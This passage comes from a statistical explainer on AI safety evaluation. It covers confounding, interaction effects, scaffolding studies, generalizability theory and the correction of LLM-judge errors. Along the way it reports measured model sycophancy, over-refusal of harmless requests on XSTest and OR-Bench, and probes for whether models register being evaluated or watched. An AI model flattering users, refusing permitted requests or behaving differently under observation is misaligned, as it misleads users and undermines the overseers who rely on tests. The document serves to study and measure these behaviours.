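Adjustment removes only the confounding that the strata capture. Suppose a log records that a request is about cyber attacks but not how advanced it is. The larger model gives harmful answers to 4% of basic cyber requests and 20% of advanced ones, and the smaller model to 5% and 25%. If 80% of the larger model's cyber requests are advanced but only 20% of the smaller model's are, their rates for all cyber requests are:

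Larger model: (0.2 × 4%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 16.8%

Smaller model: (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 25%) = 9%

The larger model is safer on both basic and advanced requests, but it looks nearly twice as dangerous as the smaller one when the cyber stratum pools the two. An analyst who adjusts for subject but not difficulty will still get the comparison wrong.

The statistician William Cochran worked out in 1968 how much bias remains when analysts divide a continuous factor, such as age or a difficulty score, into a few strata. If the factor follows a bell curve, its effect on the outcome is roughly a straight line and the strata are of equal size, the split removes about the following share of the bias from that factor:

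| Number of strata | Bias removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 6 | 92% |

Five strata are often enough when the models differ a lot, but perhaps not when they are close. If difficulty creates a spurious gap of 10 points, five strata would leave about 1 point of it, which could hide or reverse a true difference of half a point. The table is also reliable only if the log measures difficulty accurately. If the difficulty score is a rough guess, more of the bias will remain however many strata the analyst uses.

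Finer strata can make the lack of overlap worse. If a router follows a fixed rule, such as sending every request with a difficulty score above 7 to the larger model, strata fine enough to hold the score constant each contain requests handled by only one model. Broader strata can include both models, but they mix requests that the router treated differently. No adjustment method can overcome this lack of overlap without assuming something about how one model would have handled the other's requests.

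The operator can solve this problem by collecting better data. It could send a small random share of requests to the model that the router wouldn't have chosen, where that is safe. It wouldn't be safe for the biology requests that Anthropic diverts from Fable 5 to Opus 5. The operator could instead rerun a sample of logged requests through both models without showing anyone the new answers. This works best for single requests, because the user's later messages in a long conversation were replies to the original model and may make little sense after a different model's answer.

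## When a change helps in one context and harms in another

Rerunning the same requests through two models removes the confounding, but the gap between the models can still vary between kinds of requests. The effect of a change to a single model can vary in the same way. Suppose a developer adds a line to a model's system prompt, then tests the old and new versions on the same 500 chat requests and the same 500 cyber requests. With the new line, the share of harmful answers rises by 2 percentage points for chat and 10 points for cyber. Both versions received the same requests, so these figures need no adjustment, and the line increases harmful answers more for cyber requests than for chat.

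This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Adjustment is meant to remove confounding, but an interaction is a finding about how the model behaves, so testers should report it. If they report only the average effect of 6 points, a security firm will underestimate the extra harm and a chat company will overestimate it.

Confounding can also distort an interaction. If the developer gave the new prompt first to customers with unusually risky cyber requests, an estimate from usage logs would exaggerate the prompt's effect on cyber requests. Analysts need to adjust for confounders within each context before they compare effects across contexts.

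*Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) distinguishes effect modification, where researchers want to know what changing one factor does at different levels of another, from interaction, where they want to know what changing both does. Other researchers use "interaction" for both. A developer can change the system prompt but not what users ask about, so the example above is effect modification. If the developer also chooses the model's tools, the best prompt may depend on the tools, which is an interaction in the narrower sense.

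### Points, ratios and direction

Whether one effect is larger than another can depend on how the analyst measures it.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2% | 4% | +2 points | 2.0 |
| Cyber | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 1.5 |

The new line has a larger effect on cyber requests in percentage points, but a larger effect on chat requests as a ratio. The same would be true if the cyber rate had risen to any value between 22% and 40%. At 22%, the two effects would be equal in points, and at 40% they would be equal as ratios.

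VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Claiming that an interaction exists without naming the scale therefore says little beyond the fact that both factors matter.

Comparing ratios can also give a different result depending on whether the developer counts harmful or safe answers. If the developer counts safe answers, the chat rate falls from 98% to 96%, a relative fall of 2%, and the cyber rate falls from 80% to 70%, a relative fall of 12.5%. The cyber effect is now larger as a ratio as well as in percentage points. The differences in percentage points are the same size either way.

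The difference in percentage points is usually a better guide than the ratio for deciding where to act first. Restoring the old prompt would prevent 20 harmful answers per 1,000 chat requests and 100 per 1,000 cyber requests. VanderWeele and Knol give a medical example in which asbestos raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% in non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% in smokers. The ratio is larger for non-smokers (6.1 against 4.7), but removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cases, compared with 6 for non-smokers. If testers publish all four rates, readers can calculate either measure.

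The choice of scale doesn't matter when a change raises harm in one context and lowers it in another, as *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, points out. The differences then have opposite signs, and the ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. This is called a qualitative or crossover interaction, and it makes an average more misleading than any other kind does, since a large harm and a large benefit can cancel out. The training against gender bias described earlier had such an effect on questions about physical appearance.

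### Testing for unequal effects

The usual test subtracts one effect from the other and compares the result with its standard error. Each rate in the table comes from 500 responses. Ignoring the pairing, which keeps the calculation simple and would normally make it cautious, the figures are:

interaction = (30 − 20) − (4 − 2) = 8 points

standard error = √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 500] ≈ 2.9 points

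The interaction is 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.006). But many analysts use logistic regression, which compares odds ratios. In the same 2,000 responses, the odds ratios are 2.0 for chat and 1.7 for cyber, which are not significantly different (p ≈ 0.68). A logistic regression can therefore show no significant interaction even when the difference in points is large.

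Testing an interaction takes more data than testing an average effect. The average of the two effects is 6 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects. Subtracting two estimates produces as much error as adding them, but taking the average also divides the sum by two, which halves its error. With equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of the average effect.

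Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculates the sample sizes this requires. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's, so it needs 4² = 16 times as much data. If the two are equal, the interaction needs four times as much. In the example, where the interaction is larger than the average effect, it needs 2.25 times as much. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When estimates of such an interaction do reach statistical significance, they are on average more than three times too large.

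Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes the common mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. Suppose a change raises harm by 5 points on cyber requests and 3 points on chat requests, each with a standard error of 2. Only the cyber effect is significant, but the difference between the effects is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is little evidence that the change affects the two contexts differently.

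With more than two contexts, analysts can jointly test whether all the effects are equal, for example with a Wald test. This avoids searching for the widest gap and then testing it as if it were the only one. A small p-value is evidence that some effects differ, but it doesn't show which ones or by how much.

### Six models in four configurations

One large study of such interactions in AI safety concerns scaffolds, which are software around a model that splits tasks, adds steps or calls the model several times. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models as their developers offered them in February 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered the same questions in four configurations:

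- **Direct:** the model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool that searches the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ is the bias benchmark described earlier, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth set tests sycophancy by describing a user who holds an opinion and then asking the model for its own. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis publicly before collecting the data, and added the sycophancy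 set in an addendum. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. All of Gemini's sycophancy results were excluded because an older Gemini model had produced them.

Map-reduce had a pooled safe rate of 68.6%, 7.3 points below the 75.9% for direct calls. The rates for ReAct and multi-agent were 75.1% and 75.0%. Gringras had set a margin of 2 points in advance and treated any smaller effect as negligible. To pass this equivalence test, the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect has to fall inside the margin. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study is small. ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3 points) and multi-agent (−1.4 to −0.3) both passed, but map-reduce was far outside the margin.

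The pooled equivalence doesn't hold up well when the results are split by benchmark. The table shows the change in the safe rate relative to direct calls, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

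Only 4 of the 12 separate effects passed the equivalence test. Multi-agent passed overall because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ, which supplied 31% of the questions. If BBQ had supplied half the questions and the other three benchmarks a sixth each, the pooled effect would have been about −2.8 points, outside the equivalence margin.

Within BBQ, multi-agent raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions with enough information to answer. A critic that looks for bias may push models towards "not answerable" even when the text contains the answer. In a follow-up experiment that fits this explanation, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the instructions to check for bias more aggressive. Accuracy on BBQ fell in all six models compared with a direct answer, by between 2.3 points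 (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). A neutral chain of the same length changed it by less than 4 points.

The gain from map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation, because three quarters of those prompts are harmless and a model can score better by refusing less of everything. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1% instead of 57.1%), which is an improvement, but Llama 4 refused fewer dangerous requests (83.2% instead of 94.4%).

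### Opposite effects on the same questions

Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy result by less than half a point. The table shows how often each model gave an answer that didn't simply agree with the user.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
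| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

On the same 500 questions, Opus became much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. Both changes are more than five times their standard errors, even without using the pairing, so they are very unlikely to be chance results picked out from a noisy table. The other three changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. The joint test also rejects equal effects across the five models (p < 10⁻³²). The test compares odds ratios, but the conclusion that the effects differ doesn't depend on that scale, because Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions.

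It is less clear why they moved apart. When Opus split a question, it mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in the smaller questions about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Llama 4. Opus resisted agreeing with the user in 18.7% of the cases with such a mention and 46.0% of those without. However, the model writes these mentions itself, so this comparison splits the cases by a post-treatment variable. Questions that draw out a user's politics may also be the ones on which Opus is most inclined to agree, so Gringras treats the mentions only as a possible explanation.

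### How map-reduce lost the answer options

BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, and map-reduce interfered with that format. The model first rewrote each question as several smaller ones. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, answered these without seeing the original. A final call received the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picked an option.

Gringras recorded the input to each call. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 questions to be split, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to a list of options the workers had not seen.

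Gringras tested whether this mattered by giving the options back to every worker, with a note to consider them. The table shows the number of safe answers to 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
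| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For four of the five models, restoring the options recovered much of the loss. The note to consider them may also have helped, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the missing options. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, results changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

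A company that deploys this scaffold would still get the worse answers. But the 7.3-point drop is poor evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe in general, because much of it may come from how this version handles multiple-choice questions. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lowered it by only 4. The workers in the LangChain version also saw the original question.

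### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested format separately. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, directly and through a scaffold that gave every worker the full question. The table combines results from both setups.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
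| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models scored higher on the three safety tests in open-ended form, but lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gaps may reflect scoring as well as format, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones using different instructions for each benchmark. If that grader was lenient about sycophancy, some of the 19.6-point gap on that test would come from grading. The grader probably wasn't lenient about everything, since the MMLU score was lower, but it could have been lenient on particular tests. A blinded check by human graders would be stronger evidence, but Gringras has not yet done one.

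The gaps also do not explain the losses under map-reduce. Open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but removing the answer options from the workers' input lowered them. In the format experiment, the grader assessed the open-ended answer directly, while under map-reduce the model still had to choose an option at the end.

The effect of format also depends on the model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 2.9 points higher in open-ended form than in multiple-choice form (60.0% against 57.1%), while Opus scored 32.9 points higher (75.0% against 42.1%). GPT-5.2 therefore ranked first in multiple-choice form and Opus in open-ended form. Seventy questions are too few to settle the ranking, though. On the 500 multiple-choice questions in the main experiment, Opus was ahead of GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%.

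These figures come from the October 2026 version. Gringras's earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a 16.2-point gap for BBQ instead of 4.8, and concluded that the scaffold effect "was actually a format finding". The later version drops that claim and says the experiments can't show how much of the loss comes from format and how much from reasoning.

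Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so small choices about prompts or how to read answers could have suited Opus. Without Opus, the pooled effect of map-reduce is −5.6 points instead of −7.3, and the effects of ReAct and multi-agent are no longer significant. A general advantage for Opus wouldn't explain why it did so badly under map-reduce, but the way the software read answers did affect the size of its loss. Gringras counted responses with no readable answer as unsafe. These made up 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses under map-reduce, compared with 0.3% for direct calls. Leaving them out shrinks Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

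### Is it worth testing every configuration?

Gringras argues that developers should test each combination of model, prompt and scaffold separately, and considers a single composite safety score too unreliable for deployment decisions. The sycophancy results support this, since anyone who had tested map-reduce only on Llama 4 would have wrongly expected it to help Opus.

However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Five scaffolds, four system prompts and two formats make 40 configurations for each model. Running Gringras's 2,617 questions through all of them would take more than 100,000 responses, and some scaffolds need several calls per response. Map-reduce made nearly five per question in the recorded runs. Evaluators would have to repeat the whole set for each new version of the model. Gringras rates the cost of testing a scaffold that splits tasks as medium and of reporting both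 formats as low, but those ratings are for individual checks, not for every combination.

Showing that a configuration is safe enough also takes more data than finding a large problem. Gringras calculates that, at a safe rate of 90%, testing 500 questions per configuration gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points. A tester would need about 3,900 questions per configuration to have the same chance of showing that a harmless scaffold stays within the 2-point margin. Pairing would reduce that number.

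Testing many configurations will also produce false alarms. Gringras's main experiment allows 69 comparisons between a scaffold and direct calls, each for one model on one benchmark. If no scaffold had any effect, three or four would still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Gringras corrects for this, but a company that tests its own configurations might not. Significant results will also tend to overstate the size of the effect, for the same reason that significant interactions do in small experiments.

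Developers can limit both problems by choosing what to test. They should at least test the configurations they plan to release, in the format their customers will use. Before running a benchmark, they can inspect the input to each model call, which takes little effort and would have revealed the missing answer options. They can then run a small test of the remaining configurations to find large drops, and a second test on new questions to check whether those drops are real. A clean result rules out only large drops, because this screening could miss a modest one in a single context.

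## How much of a safety score belongs to the model

A company that has tested a few configurations may want to know which model would be safer in the ones it skipped. Generalizability theory estimates how well a ranking from one set of test conditions would hold under similar conditions. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) for tests of people. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner, and some pupils do better on some topics than on others. A model's safety score depends in a similar way on the wrapper and the requests.

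### Splitting a score into parts

In the theory's terms, the model is the object of measurement. The wrappers and the items (individual requests) are facets, meaning test conditions that could have been different. The table shows safe rates for two invented models, J and K, on the same items in two wrappers.

| | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Model K | 80% | 76% | 78% |
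| Average | 85% | 73% | 79% |

J's 90% is the sum of four parts:

90 = 79 (overall average) + 1 (model J) + 6 (wrapper 1) + 4 (J combined with wrapper 1)

The 6 points for wrapper 1 don't affect the ranking, because both models get them. The last 4 points are an interaction between model and wrapper, which makes the ranking depend on the wrapper. J leads by 10 points in wrapper 1 and trails by 6 in wrapper 2.

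With many models, wrappers and items, analysts estimate the variance of each part, which measures how much that part differs from case to case. Four of these variances affect how well a test ranks the models:

- **σ²m (model):** differences between the models' averages over all wrappers and items.
- **σ²mw (model by wrapper):** differences in how each model responds to each wrapper.
- **σ²mi (model by item):** differences in which items each model finds hard.
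- **σ²res (residual):** everything else, including random variation between repeated responses.

For a test that gives every model the same n items in each of k wrappers, the generalizability coefficient is

coefficient = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw / k + σ²mi / n + σ²res / kn).

The coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' scores on this test and their averages over all the wrappers and items that the testers might have used. If the scores follow bell curves, the safer of two randomly chosen models gets the better score about 85% of the time when the coefficient is 0.80, a conventional target. This falls to about 65% at 0.20 and to 50%, or chance, at 0.

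### Why more items can't replace more wrappers

Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 25 for model, 100 for model by wrapper, 500 for model by item and 1,500 for the residual.

| Wrappers | Items | Responses per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 100 | No limit | 0.83 |

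Adding items shrinks only the last two terms of the formula. With one wrapper, the model-by-wrapper term stays at 100, so the coefficient can't exceed 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20. Ten wrappers cut that term to 10, so the same 1,000 responses per model give a coefficient three times as high as with one wrapper.

The formula treats the wrappers as a random sample from a larger set of wrappers that all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires different versions of a prompt to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. It also warns that averaging within one design can't remove the effect of a choice that stays fixed throughout, such as the scoring method.

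### One probe and 36 wrappers

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness. Devbunova's two-by-two experiment had shown that such probes can detect a prompt's format rather than its purpose. Noël looked instead at the wording researchers use to build a probe.

Each probe is a direction in a model's activations. Researchers compute it as the difference between the average activations for prompts that announce an evaluation and for prompts that describe ordinary use. On a new set of prompts, they check how often a random evaluation prompt lies further along this direction than a random ordinary one. The probe's score is how far that share is from 0.5, at the layer where the gap is largest.

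Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, and put the same task text in each. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gave 36 wrappers, and so 36 directions for each model. Noël scored them all on the same 400 prompts. The main results come from four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the scores for three of the wrappers.

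| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

All three rows use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching. A researcher who chose the first row would report that awareness of testing grows with model size, and one who chose the last would report the opposite, although that trend comes entirely from the smallest model. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

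Two earlier studies disagreed about the direction of this trend. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose with size, and Manek (2026) found that they fell. Both published correlations lie within Noël's range, so the choice of wrapper could explain the disagreement. The two studies also tested different models, which could explain it too.

A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. To check this, Noël split the 400 prompts in half 20 times and recalculated the 36 trends on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the shorter tests, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain most of the variation in the trends. But both halves used the same four models, so this check can't show whether other models would follow the same trends.

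The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The coefficient for the usual design, with one wrapper, was 0.018, so in a comparison of two models, the one with the higher true score would rank first about 54% of the time. Unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, because the model-by-wrapper variance is more than 45 times the model variance, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

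That second limit assumes the number of items stays the same. Once there are many wrappers, the items become the main source of error, so adding items does help. With unlimited wrappers and about 3.4 times as many items, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.80. Noël also estimates that nine wrappers would be enough with the existing items, but only if the models differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores have a range of 0.102, while the models' averages over Noël's 36 wrappers have a range of only 0.023.

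#### How far the figures carry over

Four models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. Even with perfect measurement, a variance estimated from four models drawn from a normal distribution has a 95% confidence interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. But if the true model variance were 14 times Noël's figure and the other variances stayed the same, the coefficient would still be only about 0.20.

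Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, and found both positive and negative correlations in each family. The coefficient was 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2, and the model accounted for 3.2% and 13.1% of the variance, respectively. The general finding therefore holds in all three families, but the figure of 0.018 applies only to Qwen2.5.

Noël designed the 36 wrappers rather than sampling from those researchers use. If researchers' wordings are more alike than Noël's, the wrapper has less influence in practice than these figures suggest. Noël replies that the published correlations fall inside the range. This shows the range includes current practice, but two studies can't show how widely current practice varies.

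The 36 wrappers also aren't independent draws, because they combine only six framings of each kind. Treating them as independent would give a coefficient of 0.629 for the average over all 36, while an analysis that accounts for the crossed design gives 0.257. Developers who build test prompts by combining a few openings with a few endings could make the same mistake.

The estimation method could also produce a small variance share. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) argues that readers can't interpret such a share until they know what the same calculation gives on data with no instrument effect. In a related check, Noël measured how well the 36 wrappers agreed in ranking the four models. Agreement was 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a typical value of 0.740 in simulated data where the models really differed.

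Finally, these are probe scores, not rates of harmful answers, which may depend less on the wrapper.

### Adding tasks to agent leaderboards

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. Their main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and cover 29,923 attempts at tasks across 9 benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They count the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.) The study measures task success rather than safety. Each attempt scores 1 if the agent completed the task, such as fixing a software bug or changing a flight booking, and 0 if it didn't.

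The formula is the same as before, with scaffolds in place of wrappers and tasks in place of items. The table shows the coefficient for ranking models alone, its limit if the benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind, and the coefficient for ranking model-scaffold pairs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Complete systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
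| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the gain would be 0.005. The remaining error comes from models that do well in one scaffold and badly in another, and adding tasks wouldn't reduce it.

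All nine benchmarks rank complete systems reliably. A customer who buys a finished agent can use these rankings, because the scaffold comes with the product. A developer who wants a model for a new scaffold needs a ranking of the models themselves, which is much less reliable on most of the benchmarks.

The individual figures are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. USACO had 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. The estimates for these two benchmarks must depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions about how scaffolds affect scores. CORE-Bench Hard provides better evidence, with 56 combinations for 34 models.

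Hardy and colleagues suggest testing more scaffolds, or spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks. They project that spreading the tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of using one would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Using more benchmarks is better suited to supporting a claim about general ability than to choosing an agent for one kind of work.

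Gringras estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for ranking five models by safety score across scaffolds and benchmarks, but the 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879 is too wide to tell whether such rankings are reliable.

### What a low coefficient means

A ranking of models can fail to generalize across wrappers even when testers have measured every rate precisely. Suppose each rate for models J and K comes from 10,000 requests. The standard error of J's 90% is then 0.3 points, and J is clearly safer in wrapper 1, as K is in wrapper 2. The low coefficient means only that neither result is a good guide to which model is safer in a third wrapper.

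A company that will always use wrapper 1 doesn't need to generalize to other wrappers. For that company, the model-by-wrapper variance is part of what it wants to measure, so it moves from the error to the numerator. In the earlier example with one wrapper and 100 items, the coefficient rises from 0.17 to

(25 + 100) / (25 + 100 + 5 + 15) = 0.86.

The responses are the same in both cases, so testers who report a coefficient should say which conditions the ranking is supposed to cover.

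A low coefficient can also mean that the models are nearly equally safe, which leaves little difference for any test to detect. Adding a few very different models will raise it without making the test better. When Noël added the SmolLM2 family, the coefficient for comparing model families with one wrapper rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël doesn't count this as an improvement, because the new models all had fewer than 2 billion parameters and the analysis couldn't separate the effect of family from that of size.

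The coefficient concerns only the order of the models. *Medical education assessment*, an overview of the theory, explains that a different coefficient, called phi, applies when the scores themselves matter. Phi also counts as error any effect that all models share, such as the 6 points that wrapper 1 adds for both J and K. A regulator who requires a safe rate of at least 75% needs phi, because J would pass in wrapper 1 and fail in wrapper 2. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of the scores was close to zero on several.

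Neither coefficient can show that the scores are correct. If a grader wrongly marks one model's responses as harmful in every wrapper, the formula counts the mistake as a real difference between the models, and the coefficient may go up.

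## Graders that err more in some contexts than in others

A grader's mistakes can also make two contexts look different when the model is equally safe in both. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader labels harmful, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. The harmful rate that testers observe combines correct detections with false alarms:

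observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of chat requests and 10% of medical requests, and the grader makes more mistakes on the medical answers.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct detections | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.90 | 0.98 | 9.0% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Medical | 0.70 | 0.90 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 16.0% |

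The whole 5.2-point gap comes from the grader's errors, and testing more requests wouldn't shrink it. The same errors could also hide a real difference. If the true medical rate were only 1.3%, the observed rate would be 10.8% in both contexts.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If 1% of responses were actually harmful, even the more accurate chat grading would flag 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged responses would be safe. Errors may also vary by language because, as Beyer and colleagues note, developers train and evaluate judge models mostly on English data.

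### Correcting the observed rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two contexts this gives

Chat: (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.88 = 10%

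Medical: (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 10%

The correction works here because it uses each context's own error rates. If testers had pooled equal numbers of chat and medical responses, they would have measured a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94. Correcting with those figures would give rates of 6.5% for chat and 13.5% for medicine, widening the false gap from 5.2 points to 7.0. Shared error rates always widen a gap because the formula subtracts the same amount from both observed rates and then divides both by a number below 1.

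Lee and colleagues allow the share of harmful responses to differ between the test and the human-labeled sample, but assume the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs of peer-review items, then applied them to 65,704 pairs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the assumption can fail. Its data measure accuracy on exam questions, not safety. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under two graders, with 95% intervals for the last row.

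| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Both graders judged Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so it magnifies any error when the grader is weak. Using separate error rates for each model's answers no longer gave a wrong result with a narrow interval, but the new intervals were too wide to be useful.

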